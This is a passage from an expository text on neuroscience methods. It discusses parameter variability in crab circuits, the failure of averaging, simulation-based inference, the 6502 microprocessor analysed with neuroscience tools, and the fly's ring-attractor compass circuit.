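The rhythm did carry some information about the parameters. The fast, medium and slow groups used different pacemakers, so cycle length is a clue to the pacemaker cell. In the circuits that passed, the synapse from LP to PY was nearly always weak and the one from PY to LP tended to be strong, as in real animals, although nobody had built those tendencies into the database.

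### How much real crabs differ

A database of models shows what the equations allow, but animals may use only a small part of that range. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether databases can adequately show how much real circuits vary. The database result doesn't seem to depend on this one type of model neuron. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of much simpler simulated circuits with closely matched timing, in which seven of 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of their permitted values. But those circuits are also models, and only measurements of real circuits can resolve the objection.

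*Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) reported voltage-clamp measurements of the same identifiable neuron in 22 preparations of the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. The peak conductances of three kinds of potassium channel varied by factors of 2.9, 3.1 and 4.0.

Goaillard et al. (2009) measured synapses and the rhythm in the same crabs. In 22 animals, the synapse from AB to LP averaged 97 nS (standard deviation 32), and the one from PD to LP averaged 57 nS (standard deviation 23). In 15 animals, a current that a signalling peptide switches on in LP varied almost sixfold. They also measured messenger RNA, the gene copies from which a cell makes its channels, for six channel genes, and found that it too varied considerably between animals.

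Goaillard et al. give two reasons why measurement error can't explain most of the spread among crabs. First, the two PD neurons of a single crab have similar amounts of messenger RNA, while PD neurons from different crabs do not. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes this pattern for one channel gene, with amounts that vary three- to fourfold across animals but agree closely within each. Second, many of the measured quantities correlate strongly with each other, which random errors would tend to prevent.

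The parameters therefore do vary between real animals, but much less than between the models in the database. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) gives a two- to sixfold range across animals for any one parameter, whereas the model synapses could range from 0 to 100 nS.

Not all the differences between these crabs leave the output unchanged. Cycle lengths in 69 crabs ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, although the bursts kept roughly the same positions within the cycle. In crabs with a stronger synapse from PD to LP, the LP burst tended to start later in the cycle. The correlation was 0.77, so the strength of this synapse accounts statistically for about 59 per cent of the variance in that timing.

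Other differences partly cancel. Crabs with a stronger synapse from AB to LP tended to have a weaker one from PD to LP. The standard deviation of their combined strength was 19 per cent of the mean, compared with about 26 per cent if the two synapses had varied independently. Goaillard et al. caution that such a correlation may be a by-product of how cells make their channels and may not be necessary for the rhythm.

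### Why averaging can fail

Averaging measurements from many animals, as a modeller normally would, can produce a model that doesn't work, even if every measurement is perfect. Suppose, for example, that a circuit produces its rhythm only if two conductances satisfy *g*<sub>1</sub> × *g*<sub>2</sub> = 4. Animals with the pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have the rhythm. Their average is (2.5, 2.5), whose product is 6.25, so a model built from the averages would not produce the rhythm.

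The rhythm in this example determines the product of the two conductances but not their individual values. Multiplying one conductance by any number and dividing the other by the same number changes nothing the observer can see. A change that alters the internal parameters but leaves everything measured the same is called a symmetry.

Golowasch and colleagues found the same failure in a realistic model neuron. They gave it 2,000 random sets of five conductances, and 164 of these made it fire one spike per burst. When they gave it the average of those 164 sets, it fired three spikes per burst. They also drew 500 sets from within one standard deviation of the average, accounting for correlations between conductances, and only 28 per cent of these produced one spike per burst.

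A neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start a second spike and enough of one potassium conductance to end the first. One-spike neurons are therefore low in at least one of the two, and they form an L shape on a graph of these conductances. One had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), while another had 50 and 100. The average of all 164 fell in the empty area between the arms of the L, where both conductances are high enough for extra spikes.

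Measuring sodium in some animals and potassium in others would show that low values of each are common, but not that a high value of one goes with a low value of the other. Golowasch and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several components in the same preparation. They also note that averaging often works. In their model, averaging the neurons that fired two spikes gave a neuron that fired two, and the same was true for higher numbers of spikes.

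### Heat, acid and potassium

Circuits that look alike at rest may behave differently when an experimenter disturbs them. An intervention can distinguish two such circuits only if it affects them differently. In the toy rule, doubling *g*<sub>1</sub> makes the product 8 in both animals, so it doesn't reveal how they differ. Adding 1 to *g*<sub>1</sub> makes the product 8 in the first animal and 5 in the second.

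Heat affects every channel and synapse at once, but not equally. The Q<sub>10</sub> of a process is the factor by which it changes when the temperature rises by 10°C. Marder gives a range of about 1.5 to 4 for many biological processes. Between 7°C and 23°C, a process with a Q<sub>10</sub> of 1.5 therefore becomes about twice as fast, and one with a Q<sub>10</sub> of 4 about nine times as fast. In nearly all crabs, the pyloric rhythm speeds up over this range but keeps its pattern, even though such unequal changes could ruin the circuit's timing.

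At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal. Marder argues that this is what one would predict if the animals had different conductances. That inference is reasonable, but the breakdown alone doesn't show which conductances differ. An animal's history also matters. Preparations from crabs caught in 2006, 2012, 2016 and 2021 all looked normal at 11°C. By 31°C, those from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had robust rhythms.

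Researchers have also disturbed the circuit chemically. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, they heated preparations from 11°C to about 33°C in normal, acidic and alkaline solutions, and found that the highest temperature at which a preparation kept its normal rhythm depended on the pH. Raising potassium outside the cells affects the circuit differently, by changing potassium's equilibrium potential. Marder reports that high potassium leaves changes that last for many hours and become visible only when the experimenter disturbs the circuit again. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, it is still unclear whether extreme heat, acidity and potassium all break the rhythm in the same way.

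In a simulation, researchers know the parameters and can trace differences in response to them. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) added temperature to Prinz and colleagues' model and found that circuits with similar rhythms but different conductances differ in how well they withstand heat. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 model circuits with similar output and different parameters. The circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the conductances of their neurons.

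The figure of 452,516 therefore counts circuits that work under one set of conditions. Prinz and colleagues expected fewer to pass if the circuits also had to work under the chemical signals that adjust the rhythm in a living animal.

### Inferring the whole set of parameters

Prinz and colleagues could try every combination because they used a coarse grid and ready-made neurons. If each of the 24 membrane conductances and seven synapses in their model could take five values, there would be about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> circuits. Simulation-based inference estimates which parameter sets are compatible with a recording, and how probable each one is, without an exhaustive search.

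The method starts with a prior, *p*(*θ*), which states how probable each set of parameters *θ* is before anyone looks at the recording. Bayes' rule then gives the probability after seeing data *x*, called the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}$$

For a complicated circuit, nobody can calculate *p*(*x* | *θ*), the probability that given parameters would produce exactly this recording, but a computer can easily simulate a recording from given parameters. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) explains the usual solution, neural posterior estimation. The researcher draws many sets of parameters from the prior, simulates a recording from each, and reduces it to summary features such as burst lengths. These pairs of parameters and features are used to train a neural network that takes the features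 and returns a probability distribution over the parameters. The researcher then gives it the features of a real recording. The same network can analyse further recordings without retraining, as long as the same model applies.

For the toy rule with a measured product of 4, the answer would be a curved ridge that passes through (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) but misses (2.5, 2.5). The ridge would show a modeller that the data determine the product but not the ratio.

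Gonçalves and colleagues needed 18 million simulations when they applied the method to the pyloric circuit in 2020, according to *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). They needed so many partly because most random parameters produce no usable rhythm. *Sequential Neural Score Estimation* (2022) reports that over 99 per cent of draws from the prior gave features that were not well defined. Its method works in rounds, using each round's estimate to choose the next simulations. After nine rounds and about 200,000 simulations, 81 per cent of the draws gave valid features.

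*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* also reduced the number of simulations, using a classifier to avoid parameters that were unlikely to work. Simulating the circuit with the average of the posterior produced voltage traces that closely resembled the real recording. Averaging is evidently safe for some sets of compatible parameters, but a modeller has to check each set.

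These methods can give a wrong posterior, so researchers test them on simulated recordings whose parameters they know. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, trained its networks on 3 million pyloric simulations and used 300 more for such checks. A region calculated to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true parameters should contain them in about 90 per cent of cases. Passing this test shows that the inference is accurate for circuits that match the model. If a real crab has a channel that the model lacks, the method will still return a posterior, and the 300 simulations would not reveal the error.

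### Different mechanisms or different settings

Prinz and colleagues wrote that similar activity can arise from very different "underlying mechanisms", but one could also say that their circuits have one mechanism with different settings. At a coarse level of detail, the mechanism is a pacemaker that inhibits two followers, which rebound at different speeds. Two circuits that fit this description and differ only in synapse strength have the same parts doing the same jobs.

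A different response to heat doesn't refute this, because changing a setting can change what a system does under stress without changing how its parts interact. Ashby's wheel on a spring swings back and forth in thin liquid and creeps to rest in thick liquid, but one equation covers both cases, and few people would say that the wheel had gained a new mechanism.

But some of the model circuits differ in their parts as well as their settings. Some that passed have no synapse from LP to the pacemaker, while others have a strong one. Cutting that synapse could change the rhythm in circuits where it is strong but would do nothing in those without it. Two of the five LP models have no calcium-dependent potassium conductance, so a drug that blocks it would affect only the other three. If a part is essential to one circuit and missing from another, the two have different mechanisms when described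 in enough detail to include that part.

The measurements in crabs give less reason to speak of different mechanisms. Goaillard et al. found inhibition from both AB and PD in all 22 crabs, in varying proportions. *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* discusses evidence that cells regulate some of their channels together, which may help each type of neuron keep its characteristic behavior. If the proportions between channels matter more than the amounts, crabs with different amounts could still have the same mechanism. Blocking one type of channel in many healthy crabs would test this. If some crabs lost the rhythm and others kept it, it would be hard to call that channel a setting of the same mechanism.

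## The 6502 microprocessor: neuroscience methods tried on a chip that is fully understood

Nobody knows the complete mechanism of the crab's stomach circuit, so nobody can check an analysis of its recordings against the right answer. One way round this is to try the analysis on a device whose real mechanism, or ground truth, is already known. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, got the idea from his school mathematics teacher, who recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik, a biologist, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, but he felt that they understood it less as the facts accumulated. He imagined how his colleagues would try to mend an old transistor radio.

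### Lazebnik's radio

Lazebnik's biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time, or they shoot the radios with metal particles and see which damage causes which fault. Someone finds that the music stops when a certain wire is lost. The wire leads to a long extendable rod, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds a graphite object, the Really Important Component, and shows that a radio can play without the rod. Each side can point to radios that support it, until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two components a radio needs.

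Anyone who knows radios will recognise two aerials, probably for different wavebands, and the switch between the bands. The biologists' observations are all correct, but removing a part shows only whether the radio needs it under the test conditions. Their results don't explain what an aerial is for.

Their catalogue would sometimes be enough for a repair. If a part is red in working radios and black in the broken one, a new red part will probably fix it. The catalogue would not help with a radio whose tunable parts are badly set, because those parts look the same and are connected the same way as in a working radio. Similarly, two crab circuits with the same wiring can have very different conductances. An engineer would use a circuit diagram that gives the value of each part, and could calculate from it what the radio should do. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken partly because he had lost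 its diagram. He thought the lack of a standard, quantitative language of this kind held biologists back.

### The chip and an engineer's account of it

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried actual methods of analysis on a more complicated device. The MOS 6502 is a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari 2600 games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casings of several of these chips in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon under a microscope. They traced 3,510 transistors and all the connections between them, using software and hand labelling. Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two.

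This wiring diagram is a connectome, a map of which units connect to which. A simulator built from it calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Each behaviour was ten seconds of a game starting up by itself, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play and had no joystick input.

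An engineer would explain the chip as a machine that reads an instruction from memory, carries it out, and reads the next one. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off, including registers, which each store eight bits, and an arithmetic unit, which can add or subtract the contents of registers. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders. Each of these adds two bits and any carry from the column to the right, as in pencil-and-paper addition. The one-bit adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. With this explanation, someone can trace an instruction in a game down to the switching of individual transistors.

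Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods would lead towards such an account. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the deadlock they were trying to get around. Neuroscientists need the data to tell whether their algorithms are useful, but they need to test the algorithms to tell whether the data will be useful.

### What the wiring and the recordings revealed

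The first method used a clustering program to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types, based only on their connections. One type stores bits from one clock tick to the next. Two others mostly act as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controls how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. All 3,510 transistors are physically alike, so the types reflect the circuits the transistors belong to. Jonas and Kording call this result superficially impressive but nowhere near an understanding of the processor. That seems a little harsh, since an engineer's account does include which transistors store bits. However, the program only grouped the transistors, and people who knew the chip had to identify what each group did.

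Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, the equivalent of a neuron's action potential. They first drew tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to show how a neuron's firing rate depends on something the animal sees or does. Their curves related each transistor's recent spike rate to the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the chip's work change from one stage of the game to the next.

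They then examined which of 64 transistors switched on together. Most pairs were hardly correlated, yet predictions that assumed the transistors acted independently were badly wrong about how many would switch on at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

Averages over regions of the chip also resembled brain data. Electrodes and scanners often pick up the combined activity of many neurons, and Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching of neighbouring transistors and smoothing the result. Each region had its own rhythms, and the strength of the signal varied with frequency roughly as it does in brains. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

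Jonas and Kording used the regional averages to look for influences between regions, with a method called Granger causality. It compares two predictions of a signal *Y*, one from the past of *Y* alone and one that also uses the past of another signal *X*:

$$Y_t = \sum_k a_kY_{t-k} + e_t, \qquad Y_t = \sum_k a'_kY_{t-k} + \sum_k b_kX_{t-k} + e'_t$$

If the errors *e′* are reliably smaller than the errors *e*, then *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. Despite the name, this is a statement about prediction. In the version Jonas and Kording used, both equations also include the past of the other recorded regions.

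Some of the results were right, but nobody could have told which ones without already knowing how the chip works. The decoder does affect the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and the registers do affect the accumulator, the register used for arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong the analysis indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

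The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates the activity of each transistor as a weighted sum of a few shared time courses, with no negative numbers allowed. Jonas and Kording used six time courses, a number they chose by hand because it was the easiest to interpret. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

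These were real discoveries about the chip, although Jonas and Kording thought they did little to explain how it processes information. They made the matches by comparing the six curves with 25 signals they already knew. Someone without that list might have guessed that a steady alternation was a clock, but would have found it much harder to identify the read-write signal.

### There is no Donkey Kong transistor

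Jonas and Kording intervened in the chip in only one of their experiments. They permanently forced one transistor on, started each game, and checked whether the chip drew the first frame, then repeated this for every other transistor. Neuroscientists call such an experiment a lesion study.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
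| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than there are transistors.)

Damaging a transistor can stop Donkey Kong alone even though no part of the processor is specific to that game. The game is a list of instructions held in a separate memory, and the same processor carries out the instructions of every game. Suppose Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first frame and the other two games don't. Damaging a transistor that only this instruction needs would then stop only Donkey Kong. If the researchers had tested a fourth game that used the same instruction early on, it would have failed too, and the transistor would no longer have looked specific to one game.

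The 1,565 harmless lesions can also be misread. Some of these transistors may matter only after the first frame. Others may need to be on during start-up, so forcing them on would change nothing.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. For example, suppose the chip only adds pairs of numbers, and a fault holds the carry into the fifth binary digit, which is worth 16, at 1. The chip would then give 18 for 1 + 1 but still give 16 for 7 + 9, because that sum needs the carry anyway. A few dozen sums would show that the damaged part carries from the fourth digit to the fifth. Hodgkin and Huxley similarly learned a great deal about the squid axon by setting the voltage and measuring the exact current. They would have learned far less by damaging the membrane and checking whether the axon still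 fired.

### A working copy without an explanation

Jonas and Kording remark in passing that their study would have been impossible without the wiring diagram. A computer can use the diagram and the rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs to run the games, by applying the rule to every transistor repeatedly. The calculation doesn't need to refer to adders or registers. Someone who had never heard of either could copy the chip's mechanism transistor by transistor and still be unable to explain how it adds.

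The Visual6502 group needed some knowledge of chip design to infer another 1,018 transistors that their photographs couldn't show. These transistors mainly keep wires at a high voltage by default. Inferring them from the rest of the circuit took much less knowledge than explaining the processor would.

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported the study and concluded that we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the failure of the analyses, because the data came from a working duplicate of the chip. Jonas and Kording identify a more direct obstacle to copying a brain, which is that nobody can yet measure how each neuron and synapse turns its inputs into outputs.

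What counts as a copy also depends on its purpose. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy* (2025), contrast two cases of reverse engineering. European potters trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain wanted a material with the same properties, such as whiteness and translucency. Soviet and Eastern European engineers who cloned IBM's System/360 computers wanted machines that would run IBM's programs and give the same outputs. The engineers succeeded within a few years, with the help of licences and industrial espionage, but the insides of the clones often differed from IBM's. One model, the ES-1040, combined several features that no single IBM model had. The fact that the clones ran IBM's programs as the originals did was therefore not evidence that they had a similar internal design.

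Guest and colleagues accuse cognitive scientists of confusing these two goals. Many of them describe the mind as a computation, which could run on any suitable hardware, but then judge their models by how closely the models' internal parts resemble a brain. Guest and colleagues consider this resemblance irrelevant to reverse engineering a computer.

The 6502 is an awkward case for this division. Guest and colleagues quote the engineer Michael Rekoff, who wrote in 1985 that a microprocessor probably couldn't be reproduced from specimens. The Visual6502 group later did this in software by copying the chip's structure, and the copy ran video games. Someone who only wants the same outputs can ignore the structure, but Jonas and Kording were asking how one particular chip works.

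Guest and colleagues are more persuasive when they criticise the view that nobody understands a thing until they can make one. They point out that anyone who understood the mind could then build one, which they consider unrealistic. The 6502 simulator shows that the converse is also false, because people can make a thing without understanding it.

### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that neuroscientists were divided when Jonas presented the work at a workshop. Some said they had had the same idea years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip gives the same response every time, while a brain's responses vary. Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. Learning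 changes a brain's connections, so its software and hardware are the same thing, but a chip's wiring stays fixed whatever program it runs. Sejnowski also notes that evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip to exact specifications.

Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is deterministic and has only a few thousand parts, and an experimenter can access all of them in the simulation. This answers Sejnowski's first two points, because variable responses and spare circuits would make recordings and lesions harder to interpret.

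His point about software is stronger. We wouldn't expect a general-purpose processor to contain parts for one particular game, but an animal's wiring embodies what it has evolved or learned to do. Jonas and Kording mention that damaging single neurons can markedly change behaviour in the worm *C. elegans*, and that damaging one particular neuron can do the same in the fly. A lesion that abolishes only one behaviour is better evidence of specialisation in a worm than in a 6502, although it still doesn't explain what the neuron computes.

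The choice of games also matters, because starting a game involves many functions at once and leaves others unused. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that this limited all their experiments. They defend games as a natural behaviour for the chip, and point out that experimenters can't load a custom program into an animal. But neuroscientists often try to design tasks that engage only one kind of computation. The study is therefore strong evidence about what standard analyses reveal when the behaviour is complicated and the analyst has no hypothesis, but weaker evidence about research in which each experiment tests an idea suggested by the last. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known to expect adders, they could have looked for them, and Jonas told Science News that the field should push towards testable theories.

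### Repair, replacement and control

Jonas and Kording judged the methods against a textbook explanation of the chip. Nobody has such an explanation for the brain, so neuroscientists need another way to tell whether they understand it. Lazebnik's test was whether someone could repair the system. Jonas and Kording also discuss a second test, whether someone can describe a part accurately enough to build a synthetic replacement.

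Brute force can meet both criteria. If a 6502 has one transistor stuck on, someone with the simulator could diagnose the fault by simulating all 3,510 such faults and looking for matching symptoms. Diagnosing two stuck transistors would take about 6.2 million simulations, which is tedious but doesn't require knowing what a register is. Someone can also build a substitute for any part of the chip by copying the transistors in that part.

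Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose a test intended to exclude such methods. An investigator, human or machine, may examine the system in full detail, but must then write a program of limited length. Given a desired behaviour, the program has to return the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or report that none exists within an agreed limit. The program may try only a limited number of interventions on the system. A short program has no room for a simulation of the whole system or a table of every possible intervention, so it has to rely on a compact summary of how the system works.

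In one example, a message enters a square grid at one corner and travels along the diagonal to the opposite corner. The task is to redirect it to any chosen point. A program that uses the diagonal can find a shortest route from it to that point. For the point in row 5 and column 2, the route has three steps. The program needs to store little more than the point's two coordinates, whereas a table would need an entry for every point in the grid.

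Another example shows why it isn't enough to know which parts raise or lower the activity of others. Suppose one output of a circuit is 10 − *s*, where *s* is a signal from inside the circuit. A second output also falls as *s* rises, and could be either 10 − *s* or 10/*s*. The goal is to make both outputs equal 5. If both are 10 − *s*, setting *s* to 5 at its source is enough. If the second is 10/*s*, *s* must be 5 for the first output but 2 for the second, so the circuit needs two separate interventions. Gurushankar and Grover argue that neuroscientists mostly lack this more detailed knowledge of the brain's reward system, even though surgeons already implant electrodes in it.

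They also prove that no algorithm can pass their test for every system if the parts can hold infinitely many values and the algorithm can't try interventions first. Such systems can run any program. Even to answer that no intervention is needed, the algorithm would have to decide whether a program already behaves as desired, and a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 rules out any general procedure for that. The proof doesn't cover the 6502, which has a finite number of states.

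The difficulty of the test depends on which behaviours the investigator has to produce. If a permanent change to one transistor counts as one intervention, the lesion experiment already shows how to stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games working. It would not show how to make the chip subtract whenever a game issues an add instruction. For that, the investigator would need to know where the chip does its arithmetic and how the decoder selects the operation.

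## The fly's sense of heading: a circuit identified by recording, stimulation and wiring

Neuroscientists studying the sense of direction had a hypothesis about the mechanism, which the analyses of the 6502 lacked. Certain neurons in a rat's brain each fire when the animal faces a particular direction, even in darkness, and in the 1990s theorists worked out what kind of circuit could produce this firing. Experimenters later found such a circuit in the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose brain is small enough for them to image, stimulate and map the same types of cell.

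### A bump on a ring

A compass in the brain should indicate only one direction at a time, keep indicating it when there is nothing to see, and move by the right amount when the animal turns. A network called a ring attractor can do all of this. Its neurons are connected as if arranged in a circle, though the cells themselves could lie anywhere, and each neuron represents one heading. Neurons with similar headings excite each other, and those with different headings inhibit each other. The network settles into a single cluster of active neurons, called a bump, whose position on the circle represents the animal's heading. Neurons in the bump keep each other active, so the bump outlasts the input that created it. They also inhibit the rest of the ring, which prevents a second bump from forming.

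Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use this simple version:

$$\tau\frac{dh_j}{dt} = -h_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\left[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k) + v\sin(\theta_j-\theta_k)\right]\phi(h_k) + c$$

Here *h*<sub>j</sub> is the total input to neuron *j*, θ<sub>j</sub> is the heading it stands for, *N* is the number of neurons, τ is a time constant and *c* is a constant input to every neuron. The function φ gives a neuron's output, which equals its input if the input is positive and is zero otherwise. The *J*<sub>E</sub> term excites neurons within 90° of an active one and inhibits those further away. *J*<sub>I</sub> is negative, so its term inhibits all neurons equally. The animal's turning speed is *v*. When *v* is positive, the sine term adds input on one side of the bump and removes it on the other,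 so the bump moves.

An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The bump recovers its shape if something distorts it, but if something pushes it along the ring, it stays in its new position. Every position is equally stable, so the network can remember any heading.

### Watching the bump

Experimenters first saw the fly's bump through calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when the neuron fires. Geneticists can make chosen neurons produce an indicator, a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. A microscope then records the brightness of many cells at once.

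The glow takes a few hundredths of a second to rise, far longer than an action potential lasts, and fades even more slowly, so it can't show which of two neurons fired a millisecond earlier. Spatial resolution is also limited in practice, because experimenters usually divide the ring into 16 or 32 regions and measure the average brightness of each, which can combine the signals of several cells. These limits matter little for following a bump that covers a quarter of the ring and can stay in place for seconds, but they make it much harder to work out which neuron excites which.

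In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) imaged the activity of neurons with branches in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the fly's brain. Each fly walked on a ball with its head fixed, inside a virtual-reality arena that turned as the fly turned. The neurons, now often called compass neurons or E-PG neurons, showed a single bump of activity that moved around the doughnut with the fly's heading. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, though less accurately, and it persisted when the fly stood still.

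The bump persisted in darkness, so it couldn't have been only an image of the visual scene. *Coordination through Inhibition*, a modelling paper on the circuit, notes that the bump can begin a trial at a random position, so the ring isn't a fixed map of the visual field either. The bump's average width was 82° when the fly saw one bar and 85° when it saw a panorama, according to measurements that *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* takes from Seelig and Jayaraman. This similarity suggests that the network sets the width.

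At least three other explanations for the persistent bump remained possible. Each compass neuron might have some internal means of staying active without input from its neighbours. The neurons might copy a bump that a different circuit maintained, like the third cell in machine B, which always held a copy of the low bit. Or the neurons might compete for a single winner without being connected as a ring. Recording the same neurons for longer would not easily have distinguished between these explanations.

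### Writing a bump with light

Optogenetic stimulation uses light to make neurons fire. Experimenters give chosen cells a gene for a channel that opens in light and excites the cell. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, bred flies whose compass neurons made both this kind of channel and a calcium indicator. Their laser alternated between normal intensity for imaging and higher intensity for stimulation, so they could excite one spot on the ring while watching the rest.

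Researchers used tethered flies that beat their wings in place. When the researchers shone light on compass neurons away from the existing bump of activity, a new bump grew there and the old one faded. After they turned off the light, the new bump settled at a natural size and either stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the compass neurons had only been copying another circuit, the old bump should have come back then. The neurons must therefore belong to the circuit that stores the heading, although other cells may too.

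The old bump could still have disappeared because a strong bump blocked visual signals to the other compass neurons, without suppressing those neurons themselves. Kim and colleagues therefore lit two spots at once, one at a fixed power and the other at increasing power. Above some power, the second spot always suppressed the first. Mutual suppression can explain this, but blocked visual signals can't, because the laser was driving the first spot directly.

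Mutual suppression alone would also produce a winner-take-all circuit, in which any group of neurons can win and neighbouring groups have no special relationship. The bump in such a circuit should sometimes disappear and reappear far away. But in darkness, the artificial bumps drifted gradually to neighbouring positions, so something had to pass the activity from each group to the next. This counts against both a winner-take-all circuit and neurons that sustain their activity entirely by themselves.

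Many ring attractors would behave this way, so Kim and colleagues tried to narrow them down by comparing two extremes. In their global model, the interaction between neurons follows a cosine around the whole ring, so inhibition is strongest between opposite headings. In their local model, excitation reaches only nearby neurons and inhibition is the same everywhere else. With a bump of realistic width, both models explained the basic behaviour, including a single bump that persists in darkness.

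The models differed in how the bump should respond to a sudden new input. If the input is weak and wide, the bump flows towards it, but a strong, narrow input can make it jump. In the global model, a jump to a more distant spot needs a stronger input because inhibition is stronger there. In the local model, distance makes no difference beyond the range of the excitation. Kim and colleagues stimulated spots 22.5° wide, either 90° or 180° apart, and raised the laser power until the bump jumped.

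The required power did not differ significantly between the two distances. That alone is weak evidence, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. But the inputs that caused jumps were also weaker than the global model required and close to what the local model predicted. Kim and colleagues also tested intermediate models and found that only those with narrow excitation reproduced the jumps. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) quotes Vivek Jayaraman, who led the work, calling the circuit the "clearest, cleanest example" of a neural ring attractor.

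Their conclusion concerns effective connections, meaning the influence of compass neurons on each other by any route. The stimulation experiments don't show whether the narrow excitation comes from direct synapses between compass neurons or passes through other cells.

### The cells that turn the bump

Seelig and Jayaraman's recordings had shown that information about turning reaches the compass without vision, but hadn't identified the cells that deliver it. According to *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, a second population of neurons signals the fly's turning speed and moves the bump in darkness. These shift neurons, or P-EN neurons, connect the ellipsoid body with a handlebar-shaped structure called the protocerebral bridge.

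They come in two sets. Both receive the heading from the compass neurons and send it back shifted, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other and excites compass neurons on one edge of the bump, which moves the bump in that direction. Theorists had already proposed a ring with two such sets. Finding this arrangement in the fly gave the sine term in the equation a physical basis, but did not show which cells supply the inhibition or how many synapses lie between one compass neuron and the next.

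Anatomists used electron microscopy, which shows individual synapses in very thin slices of brain, and traced the cells from slice to slice to build a connectome. Noorman and colleagues write that both the connections and the activity match a ring-like attractor, including the shift neurons. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* describes a model based on four types of cell. Compass neurons and P-EG neurons excite each other in a loop that supports the bump. P-EN neurons link compass neurons to their neighbours on either side, and Delta7 neurons carry inhibition between compass neurons.

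This ruled out the possibility that the ring was only a convenient description of activity produced by quite different wiring. It didn't show how strong each connection is in a working fly, or what each neuron contributes. Noorman and colleagues point out that existing models omit some of the cell types probably involved, some fine details of the synapses, and most of the biophysics of the neurons.

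The fly's connectome was more useful than the 6502's had been, partly because researchers knew what to look for in it. A theory had already specified neighbouring cells that excite each other, broad inhibition and two sets of cells with displaced connections, so anatomists could check for each of these.

The theory allows more than one wiring, though. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the corresponding circuits of the fly and the locust, which differ in their pattern of inhibition and in some recurrent connections. Both worked as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's tolerated more noise. "Ring attractor" therefore describes both circuits correctly at one level of detail, but it leaves out the wiring differences that explain why one is faster and the other more tolerant of noise.

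### How so few neurons can hold any heading

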